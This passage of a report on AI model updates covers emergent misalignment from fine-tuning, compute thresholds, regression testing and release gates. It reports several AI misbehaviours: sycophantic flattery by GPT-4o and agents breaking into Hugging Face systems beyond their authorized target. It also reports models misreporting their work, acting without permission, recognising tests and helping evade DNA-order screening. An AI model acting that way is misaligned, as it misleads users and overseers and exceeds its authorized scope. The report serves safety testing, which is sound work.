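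Li, Dai and colleagues reject the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They argue that harm spreads to questions that the original model represents much like the training examples. They measured the distance between 822 questions and the training data in each original model's internal representations, then fine-tuned the models and scored their answers. The closer a question was to the training data, the more harmful the answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data set. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict its alignment scores afterward.

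Li and colleagues also rewrote training examples from advice into code, and from code into advice, without changing the content. The misalignment rate fell by about half on average. Someone classifying the updates by subject would have treated both versions as the same change.

This kind of impact analysis is more promising because it is based on nearness inside the model rather than on how a person would label the subject. It could help testers decide what to test first, but it isn't yet good enough to show what they can safely skip. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of questions and reported the layer of each network with the best correlation, and much of the variation was still unexplained. They also studied data already known to cause harm, whereas a company with an ordinary update doesn't know whether its data will cause any.

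### Ordinary fine-tuning

Few companies would deliberately train a model on insecure code. Wang and colleagues found that data written by people in the normal way caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. When they mixed correct and incorrect examples, the effect depended on the share of incorrect ones.

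A more common problem is that fine-tuning a model on harmless data weakens the safety training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. *GradShield* (2026) cites a large body of evidence that fine-tuning for an ordinary task makes models refuse less often and give unsafe answers more often. A bank that fine-tuned a model to summarize loan applications could therefore make it more likely to explain how to build a bomb.

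Updates don't always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. The medical version committed fewer safety violations in seven of the 14 pairs, as would be expected by chance. The UltraMedical models consistently improved, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models got worse. A reviewer who knew only that an update was medical fine-tuning could not have predicted whether it would make the model more or less safe.

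Developers have several ways to limit the damage:

- They can stop training early. In the code experiments where misalignment appeared, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned 93% of the task, on average, before it did. Stopping then avoided the problem in five of seven cases with at least 90% of the task learned. This didn't work for misalignment from medical advice, which appeared much earlier in training.
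- They can restrict how far training moves the model. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes limits on both the weights and the internal activity, and compares the method with five other defenses.
- They can add examples of good behavior. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) suggests mixing in five copies of a few dozen refusals written by the original model, then checking whether the new version refuses too much.
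- They can repair the model afterward. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. *SafeTune* (2026) provides software for such audits and repairs, but leaves open whether they survive further rounds of fine-tuning.

None of these methods removes the need to test. Domingues and colleagues cite research in which a treated model passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained a reminder of the harmful training. *Lost in Refusal* recommends repeating the safety tests in every language the model will serve, including those that weren't in the new training data.

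### How much ability a cheap update can add

The repair with 200 examples was a tiny update with a large benefit. Small updates can also produce equally large improvements in ability, and there is a way to measure them.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measure how much a technique improves a trained model by its compute-equivalent gain. This is the estimated factor by which training computation would have to increase for the model to do equally well on the same test without the technique. A gain of 5 means that the technique improves the model's result on that test as much as five times the training computation would.

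In one example, a model with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each math problem, and a second model, trained as a checker, chose the best. Together they outperformed a model with 175 billion weights that had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the compute-equivalent gain was more than 26. Training the checker took about 0.05% of the original training computation. The EU's indicator of a significant modification is a third of the original training computation, which is almost 670 times as much as the checker took.

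| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and math, none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a math test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
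| Software that lets the model plan, act and learn from failures | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science, over 67 in math | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the improvements Davidson and colleagues studied raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They took the results from other researchers' papers, and those researchers may have chosen tests that made their methods look good. The gains are also narrower than those from more training, which usually helps with almost everything. A calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues also found that step-by-step prompting produced smaller gains in newer models.

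### Reasoning models and agents

Reinforcement learning has since produced a broader gain. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) compares it with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. On a test of difficult science questions, the new training raised the score about as much as a roughly ninefold increase in initial training would have. For Anthropic's Claude models, the central estimate was about tenfold, within a range from 1 to 100. About half of the gain seemed to come from the training and half from letting the model think for longer.

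Epoch AI, a research group, thinks training the reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more computation than training the models they were built on. That extra training changed the field more than any other step in 2024, yet it would probably have fallen below a one-third threshold if that rule had applied to a model's own developer. The estimates are rough, partly because the companies haven't confirmed which model each reasoning model was built on. About a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement.

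Wider trends support this. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models' yearly improvement on its capability index nearly doubled after April 2024, from about 8 points to about 15, around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page notes that GPT-5 took less training computation than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model. A regulator who ranked models by training computation would therefore have placed GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 is newer.

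Agent scaffolding is software around a model that lets it plan, store notes and use tools. It is harder to include in this calculation because it may need no training. In the coding example in the table, GPT-3.5 with scaffolding outperformed GPT-4 with ordinary prompts, although training GPT-4 probably took ten times as much computation.

Sometimes the gain can't sensibly be expressed as a number. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 system that connected GPT-4 to web search, equipment manuals and a laboratory robot, which let it plan and carry out chemical syntheses. GPT-4 alone couldn't operate a robot, however well it scored on a chemistry test. In 2025, Epoch AI expected developers to start training agents to work together instead of relying on elaborate prompts. Some scaffolding gains would then come from training, but that training wouldn't necessarily be large enough to reach a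 threshold.

Some methods change a model with almost no computation. Afdideh and colleagues mention knowledge editing, which rewrites particular facts in the weights, and activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs. Wang and colleagues used steering to strengthen the toxic feature in GPT-4o, which made the model misaligned without retraining.

### What a threshold is good for

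The best defense of thresholds is practical. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, argues that computation is easy to quantify, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can verify it. It also tends to rise with capability and risk. A company can't lower the number by choosing an easier test, and two honest engineers with the same records should get nearly the same answer. Supporters want a threshold to catch most large changes with little effort, so a few counterexamples don't refute their case.

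The size of an update gives some indication of its effects within a single training procedure. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the same model, trained on the same data, could be well behaved after 8 steps and misaligned after 40. But size doesn't reliably show which of two different procedures will do more harm, because 40 steps on insecure code can do more harm than thousands of steps on good data.

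Advocates of compute thresholds also accept that the thresholds must change. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, recommends regular reviews as technology develops. When the EU's AI Office first proposed thresholds for modified models in April 2025, it assumed that few or no modifications were large enough to reach them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It also assumed that no modification by another company yet changed systemic risk significantly, so the threshold was meant for the future.

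A threshold is therefore a reasonable way to identify updates that certainly need a full review. There is much less evidence to support skipping a full review for every update below it.

### Capability, behavior and use

A regulator could measure the changed model instead of the training. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Commission, compares two ways to do this.

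One approach is to test broad capabilities before and after the change, then add up the sizes of the differences. Gains and losses both add to the total, so a model that rose one level in one capability and fell one level in another would have a total change of 2. Another study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores from many tests into a simpler capability measure, which regulators could use to identify the most advanced models.

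The other is to compare the two versions answer by answer. Two versions that are usually right will often agree by chance, so the measure that Pacchiardi and colleagues describe corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose both versions score 80% on a test with four options per question, and each gives one definite answer. By chance, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 1.3%, for a total chance agreement of 65.3%. If the versions give the same answer to 90% of questions, their similarity is 0.71, and if they agree on only 75%, it is 0.28. Both versions score 80% in either case, so comparing their scores would miss the difference, including any questions that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

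Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles, because a general-purpose model does so many things that no set of individual questions can represent them all. Capability profiles are a sensible way to decide whether a model is legally new, but they have a serious gap as a test of whether an update is safe, because they don't measure misalignment. In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B lost less than two points of capability on average while its misalignment shifted by 0.306. Qwen3-8B gained a point and shifted by 0.236. A reviewer with only the capability scores would have seen two models that had barely changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognize that a model's tendencies can change while its capabilities stay the same, and suggest adding a profile of tendencies, but leave this to later work.

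Behavioral tests can also miss changes. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on Betley's eight questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination on the larger set of tests. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same misalignment rate on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one kind of behavior.

Reviewers can also look for a change of use, which requires no measurement of the model at all.

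| What the reviewer looks at | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computation | Long training runs, before they begin | Cheap fine-tuning, new tools, steering | Very low if the developer shares its records |
| Capability | Gains and losses in skill, whatever caused them | Worse conduct by an equally able model, and skills that testers fail to draw out | High, because it needs broad tests of the finished system |
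| Behavior | Changed answers, including newly harmful ones | Subjects, languages and situations outside the tests | High, with people or other models to grade open answers |
| Use | A new purpose for unchanged software | Every change within the existing purpose | Low, if users report new purposes honestly |

Low-effort checks on computation and use can trigger a full review of an update, but only capability and behavioral tests can show that the update did little harm. Testers also have to run the whole system, including its tools and prompts. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat changes to tools and prompts as changes to the system and leave them out of their comparison of models.

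### An experiment with many updates

Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique that could guarantee how far a given amount of fine-tuning would change a model's behavior, and they doubted that one would appear soon. They described an experiment that could show whether a size threshold would work, but didn't propose a threshold themselves. Researchers would apply a common type of update to several models, vary its size systematically and measure how much each model changed. If size predicted the change well enough, a regulator could use the results to set a threshold.

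One of their examples is quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory. They propose reducing the precision of several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits and measuring how much ability each loses. Since regulators can't study every technique, the researchers suggest starting with the few that produce most modified models.

Domingues and colleagues studied part of this question. They varied the data and the model but kept one training procedure, and the shifts still ranged from almost zero to more than half. A fuller experiment would also vary the amount of training and include the ordinary updates that companies make, such as new customer records, system prompts and tools. With five sizes, six kinds of update, eight models and three runs of each, it would need 720 updates, each followed by full tests of capability and behavior. Researchers should also set the threshold on some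 of the models and check it on others, because a rule that fits past results may fail on a new model.

The most useful result would be the share of updates below the threshold that are harmful. To be 95% confident that this share was under 1%, researchers would need to test about 300 such updates and find none harmful, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. The sample would have to resemble the updates companies release, because one made up mostly of harmless formatting changes would make any threshold look safe.

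Researchers would tend to use small open models because of cost, although the effects of training on insecure code were most consistent in very large ones. Frontier developers could fill that gap by publishing the size, kind and test results of their own updates. The findings would also go out of date. The improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed in 2023 didn't include the reasoning training that OpenAI introduced with o1 the following year, so a threshold based on them would have been little help in assessing the most important update of 2024.

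## Can tests before release catch what an update breaks?

Neither the size of an update nor the subject of its training data reliably predicts its effects, so a developer has to test the changed model. Tests before release catch regressions, meaning things the old version did acceptably and the new one doesn't. They are much less likely to catch harms that nobody wrote a test for or that are too rare to appear in a few thousand trials.

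### What goes into a regression suite

A regression suite is a fixed set of test cases that a developer runs on each new version, comparing the results with the baseline. A language model can word a correct answer in many ways, so *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends checking for broken rules rather than changed wording. A new factual error, a weaker refusal or a leak of private data would count as a failure.

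Suppose a pharmacy chain has a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines. Its test suite would include common questions with pharmacist-approved answers. It would also include requests the chatbot should refuse, such as how to get opioids without a prescription, and harmless questions that look similar, such as how to dispose of leftover opioids. It would include both because an update can make a model refuse too much or too little.

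Past failures are a good source of test cases. If the chatbot once gave a parent the adult dose for a child, the developers can add that conversation and several variations to the suite to check that the fault hasn't come back. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The company also re-tests its models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing.

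Someone other than the developers should keep a hidden set of cases for the final check, like the sequestered X-rays in the change control plan, so that nobody can tune the model to pass it.

*Risk-based test framework* recommends running the suite automatically whenever the model, supplier, prompts or ranking of retrieved documents changes, or when the documents themselves undergo a major update. Running the whole suite each time can get expensive. *CASPER* (2026) proposes grouping related test cases and first running those that a change is most likely to affect. This is a sensible way to check small changes during development, but the developer should still run the whole suite before release.

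### From the suite to a release

In a continuous evaluation pipeline, each candidate version goes through a series of tests, many of them automatic. Between the stages are release gates, rules that the developers set in advance to determine whether the update goes any further. The pharmacy's pipeline might look like this:

| Stage | What happens | What stops the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed suite | The new version answers 2,000 questions that the current version has already answered | A wrong dose in any critical case, or a drop in accuracy of more than 1 point |
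| Safety and refusal tests | Testers try dangerous requests, old jailbreaks and harmless look-alikes | Too many dangerous answers or needless refusals |
| Hidden set | Pharmacists run 500 questions that the developers have never seen | A score well below the one on the fixed suite |
| Expert conversations | Pharmacists talk to the chatbot without a script | A serious concern that nobody has resolved |
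| Limited release | 1% of customers get the new version | Complaints above a preset level |
| Full release | Everyone gets it, and the old version stays ready | A problem on the rollback list, which sends everyone back to the old version |

Software can grade a dose because the number is either right or wrong. A person or another model has to judge whether an answer is clear and whether it leaves out a warning.

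A test can block an update only if the update must pass it before release. Otherwise, the developers may see a bad result and release the update anyway.

### An average can hide what broke

Suppose the pharmacy's current version answers 1,600 of the 2,000 questions correctly and the update answers 1,610. Accuracy has risen from 80% to 80.5%. Comparing the versions question by question gives a less comforting picture:

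| | New version right | New version wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Old version right** | 1,540 | 60 |
| **Old version wrong** | 70 | 330 |

The update fixed 70 answers and broke 60. The 60 are negative flips, questions that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan and colleagues, in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), divide negative flips by the total number of test items to get the negative flip rate, which here is 60 / 2,000, or 3%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) suggests dividing by the new version's errors instead. That gives 60 / 390, so the update introduced about 15% of the new version's errors.

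McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, checks whether the overall gain could be luck. It ignores the 1,870 questions on which both versions were right or both were wrong. If the two versions were equally accurate, each of the other 130 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The test statistic is:

(gains − losses)² / (gains + losses) = (70 − 60)² / 130 = 0.77

The statistic would have to reach 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A value of 0.77 or more would occur by chance about 38% of the time, so there is no good evidence that the update is more accurate. With 130 flips, a significant result would have required at least 77 gains against 53 losses.

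With paired results, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −0.6 to +1.6 points. It would have been more than twice as wide if the developers had tested the versions on two separate sets of 2,000 questions.

It also means that the update passes a non-inferiority test, which checks that a new version isn't worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. The pharmacy's margin is 1 point, and the interval excludes a drop that large. The update passes despite breaking 60 answers, and whether that's acceptable depends on which answers it breaks.

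Suppose 100 of the questions are about children's doses, and the update broke 12 of those and fixed 2. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. But if the developers looked at 20 such categories, they would have up to a 23% chance of finding at least one split that uneven by luck. They should write new questions about children's doses and test both versions on them.

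### One answer per question isn't enough

Some flips are noise, because a single version may answer the same question differently when asked twice. A developer can measure this noise by running the old version twice. If 25 answers change from wrong to right between the two runs and 25 change from right to wrong, then perhaps 35 of the 60 losses seen after the update were caused by the update.

To find out which ones are real, the developer has to ask each question many times. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions 50 times each, for 135,000 answers in all. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test ruled out chance as a likely explanation.

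| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Olympiad math | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Olympiad math | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
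| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every average includes both gains and losses. Xu and Wu also randomly shuffled the answers between versions 1,000 times, ran the same analysis, and found no reliable changes, so the losses in the table are very unlikely to be noise.

The last row shows how much the grading matters. A strict checker measured a drop of 3.9 points, while one that ignored small differences in format measured a drop of only 0.04 points. A person reading the answers might never notice the change, but a program that requires an exact format could stop working.

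Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests on which the models scored neither very high nor very low, so the shares would probably be lower for easy everyday questions. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who tests an update by asking each question once. They cite an earlier study of small open models in which single answers missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that hadn't.

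An update can worsen more than accuracy. *ReCatcher* (2025) tests model-written Python code for correctness, quality and speed. GPT-4o was worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo at handling missing imports (imports are the lines that load the libraries a program needs). GPT-4o mini's code had regressed in running time, which a test suite that checked only the program's output would miss.

### Training a model to break less

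Developers can also try to prevent negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues trained each new image classifier to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images that the old one got right. The new classifier can then still differ from the old one on images that the old one got wrong.

*MUSCLE* (2024) applies a similar idea to language models. It cut negative flips by 40% in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 and by 39% in an update of Vicuna, another open model, and accuracy rose by up to 7%. It helped much less when the old model was far weaker than the new one, cutting flips by only 1% to 5% in the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5. On one math test, Phi 1 got just 3.4% of the answers right, which left little to preserve, and the method reduced flips by 2% and made the new model less accurate.

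Retraining a model on more data doesn't prevent negative flips, in which the new version gets wrong an item that the old version got right. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) deals with flips in models whose newer version has simply seen more examples. An update can also make a model vulnerable to attacks on particular items that the old version resisted, which *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls robustness negative flips. For example, a new spam filter might still recognize a message but be fooled by a disguised copy that the old filter caught.

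A 40% reduction would leave the pharmacy with 36 broken answers instead of 60, but the developers would still have to find those 36.

### Rare harms need a lot of trials

If the pharmacy's developers run 30,000 test conversations and find no dangerous answers, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the chance of finding none would be about 5% (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰). When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

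A rate of one dangerous answer per 10,000 conversations may be good enough for a small pharmacy, but a service that handles 10 million conversations a day could still give 1,000 dangerous answers a day.

Showing that an update has made a rare harm more common is harder still. If the rate doubled from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the developers would need about 235,000 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks, a large number for such tests. Even if a model had no failures in 54,000 trials, the result would only support a failure rate below about 1 in 18,000.

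This arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Asking 300 questions 100 times each gives 30,000 answers but covers only 300 situations. Testers can find rare failures faster by looking where they expect them, as they do with jailbreaks, but they can't turn the results into a failure rate for ordinary customers, who don't behave like testers.

### When the grader changes too

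Nobody can read 235,000 conversations, so developers use a second model to grade them. If the grader changes, its new scores can be mistaken for a change in the product. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* points out that a supplier's update to the underlying model creates a new grader, even if the product name stays the same. The grader's instructions matter just as much. In an audit the paper cites, of software that writes notes on medical visits, changing only those instructions raised the share of suspected errors the grader confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

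Suppose the pharmacy's grader passed 92% of the old version's answers in May and 88% of the new version's in June, but the supplier updated the grader in between. If the developers saved the May answers, they can have the June grader score them again. If it passes 89% of them, 3 points of the drop come from the grader and only 1 point from the chatbot.

That calculation doesn't show which grader was right. To find out, the pharmacy needs answers that pharmacists have already labeled, and it should re-score them at regular intervals. It should also lock the grader's model version, instructions and settings before testing an update. If the supplier retires that version, the developers can run the old and new graders on the same answers before they switch.

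A grader that scores with perfect consistency can still miss some kinds of error. In one evaluation of software that supports decisions about children's care, graders using a pass/fail prompt passed 89% to 100% of the answers that doctors had rated unsafe. In another study, graders were little better than chance at detecting facts removed from a note, though they were good at detecting added or altered facts. An update that made the pharmacy's chatbot omit its warnings might therefore get a good score, so people have to read a random sample of the answers that the grader passed.

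### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and started withdrawing it three days later. The model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied.

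OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal, a score that training teaches a model to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

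The update went through four kinds of review:

- Automated tests covered subjects such as math, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.
- Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, along with high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI was also testing for deception and hallucination, but mostly to track progress, not to block a launch.
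- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- Expert testers talked to the model. Some thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems, but no test in the release process measured it. Managers trusted encouraging numbers over a few people's unease, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

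The A/B test is especially suspect because it measured users' preferences and thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the update was partly trained to win thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well on such a test because of the flattery. Including more users wouldn't have helped, since it would only have measured the same ratings and preferences more precisely.

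The rollback went fairly well. OpenAI watched the early signals for two days and decided by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning everyone to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. But by then the update had reached all of ChatGPT's GPT-4o users.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It also planned to give more weight to expert testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. The promise about blocking launches matters most, because a sycophancy test would have been useless if managers could ignore it whenever users liked the model.

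### GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the new model was better at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but had regressed in two areas. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

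On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorized scope and reporting its work to the user (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). OpenAI decided to focus on making its next models safer. Jain's statement didn't include the scores or the pass marks, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell.

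GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in. That did not guarantee that the next version would avoid the problem with scope, even though the company was watching closely for it.

Both updates looked better than their predecessors on measures that help sell products, but in 2026 OpenAI had tests for the behavior that got worse and was willing to cancel a launch because of them. The comparison suggests that the company learned from GPT-4o. It can't show that OpenAI's pipeline now catches most regressions, because the public hears about a missed one only after somebody notices it.

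### What got through to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. According to the company's own summary, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. That is close to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. A release gate keeps out only the regressions that the company considers too serious, so customers have to rely on the company's judgment of which ones are.

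An outside tester caught another problem before release. SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, received early versions of GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26. One of its tests measures whether a model refuses to help evade the checks that companies run on DNA orders. When OpenAI switched off the separate filters that block such requests, earlier models still refused every time, but this one refused only 2.1% of requests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all the requests.

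With the filters on, every version refused every request, so a test of the finished product would have found nothing wrong. But attackers sometimes get past filters, and OpenAI may turn them off for trusted customers, so a developer has to test each layer of protection separately as well as the whole system.

OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its results before release will be better than its behavior afterward, and running more of the same tests won't reveal the difference.

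### How often do pipelines miss a regression?

A few well-known cases are not enough to tell whether tests before release catch what an update breaks. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over the previous year. One conspicuous failure doesn't show how many smaller regressions the tests missed.

The most direct way to find out would be to plant faults deliberately. Software engineers do this with ordinary programs, inserting small errors and counting how many the tests catch. A developer could make 40 altered copies of a model, each with a known fault. One might flatter people more, another might stop refusing a certain kind of request, and a third might give wrong doses only in Spanish. Staff would mix these with sound updates and send them all through pre-release testing without telling the reviewers which were faulty.

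If the pipeline missed 6 of the 40, the miss rate would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 30%. The sound updates would show how often it raised false alarms, which matters because a pipeline that blocked every update would catch every planted fault. The method's weakness is that people can plant only faults they have thought of, and OpenAI's staff might well not have thought to plant sycophancy in early 2025.

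Two teams testing independently could roughly estimate how many natural faults an update contains. Suppose the developer's testers find 30 regressions, outside testers find 20, and 12 are on both lists. The outside team found 12 of the developer's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the regressions, the update has about 50 (20 / 0.4). Together the teams found 38 different regressions, so about 12 remain undiscovered.

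If a developer and an outside team each test an update, the overlap between the regressions they find can be used to estimate how many remain undetected. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It works only if the two teams search independently. If both rely on similar tests, they will tend to find the same regressions and miss the same ones, and the estimate will be too low. The outside team should therefore write its own tests before it sees the developer's.

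## Can a series of acceptable updates add up to an unacceptable one?

The tests described so far mostly compare one update with the version before it. A rule that works well for one comparison can fail over a long series, such as monthly releases over several years. Standards may slip a little with each release, or a bad update may pass by luck because a company has tried so many.

### A baseline that moves

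Suppose a model gives the right answer 90% of the time, and its maker may release any update that is at most 1 percentage point less accurate than the current version. If every update uses the full allowance, accuracy falls to 89%, then 88%, and reaches 80% after ten updates that all passed. If the maker had compared each update with the original model instead, no update below 89% would have passed.

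Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. A trial shows that a new drug is not much worse than the standard one, the new drug becomes the standard, and the next drug can be slightly worse again. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for software. They counted an update as acceptable if sensitivity and specificity each fell by no more than 5 points and at least one of them improved.

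In one simulation, the proposed updates alternated between making one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and doing the reverse. Each update was acceptable by itself, but every two consecutive updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the sensitivity of the last approved version.

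| Approval rule | Steady decline | Rise and fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the original model | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the latest version allowed bio-creep in the first simulation. Comparing it with the original prevented bio-creep but did badly in the second simulation, where the original was so weak that a later version could lose most of the model's gains and still pass. The last rule did well in both simulations because it required each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far.

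Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, suggest another option, which they didn't test. The maker gives the whole series of updates a single allowance for losses, say 2 points, and accepts no further losses once it is used up.

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, compared each new version of a model that outlines brain tumors on scans with both a fixed reference and the last release. They measured the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one, where 1 is perfect. The fixed reference scored 0.726, and no release could score below 0.676. A new version also had to score at least as high as the last release. The seventh version reached 0.742, and the next five scored between 0.698 and 0.723, so the system rejected them. All five were above the fixed floor, so that floor alone would have allowed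 the score to fall from 0.742 to 0.698.

### The 737 MAX and chains of medical devices

The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967. It approved the later generations, including the 737 MAX in 2017, as changes to that design rather than as new aircraft. Under this kind of approval, parts of the aircraft can meet older rules instead of the current ones.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS was originally meant for rare high-speed maneuvers and needed two different signs of trouble before it acted. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail about four times as far, and left it dependent on a single sensor that measured the angle of the nose to the airflow. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognize a false activation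 as a familiar fault and correct it. In both crashes, a bad reading from one sensor set off MCAS repeatedly, and the crews couldn't recover.

Each of these decisions had a reason, but together they let one faulty sensor activate a powerful system. Approving the MAX by comparison with an older design made it easier to treat MCAS as a small addition to a familiar aircraft. The case is only partly bio-creep, though, because 737s hadn't been getting steadily more dangerous for fifty years, and a thorough review of MCAS alone might have found the fault.

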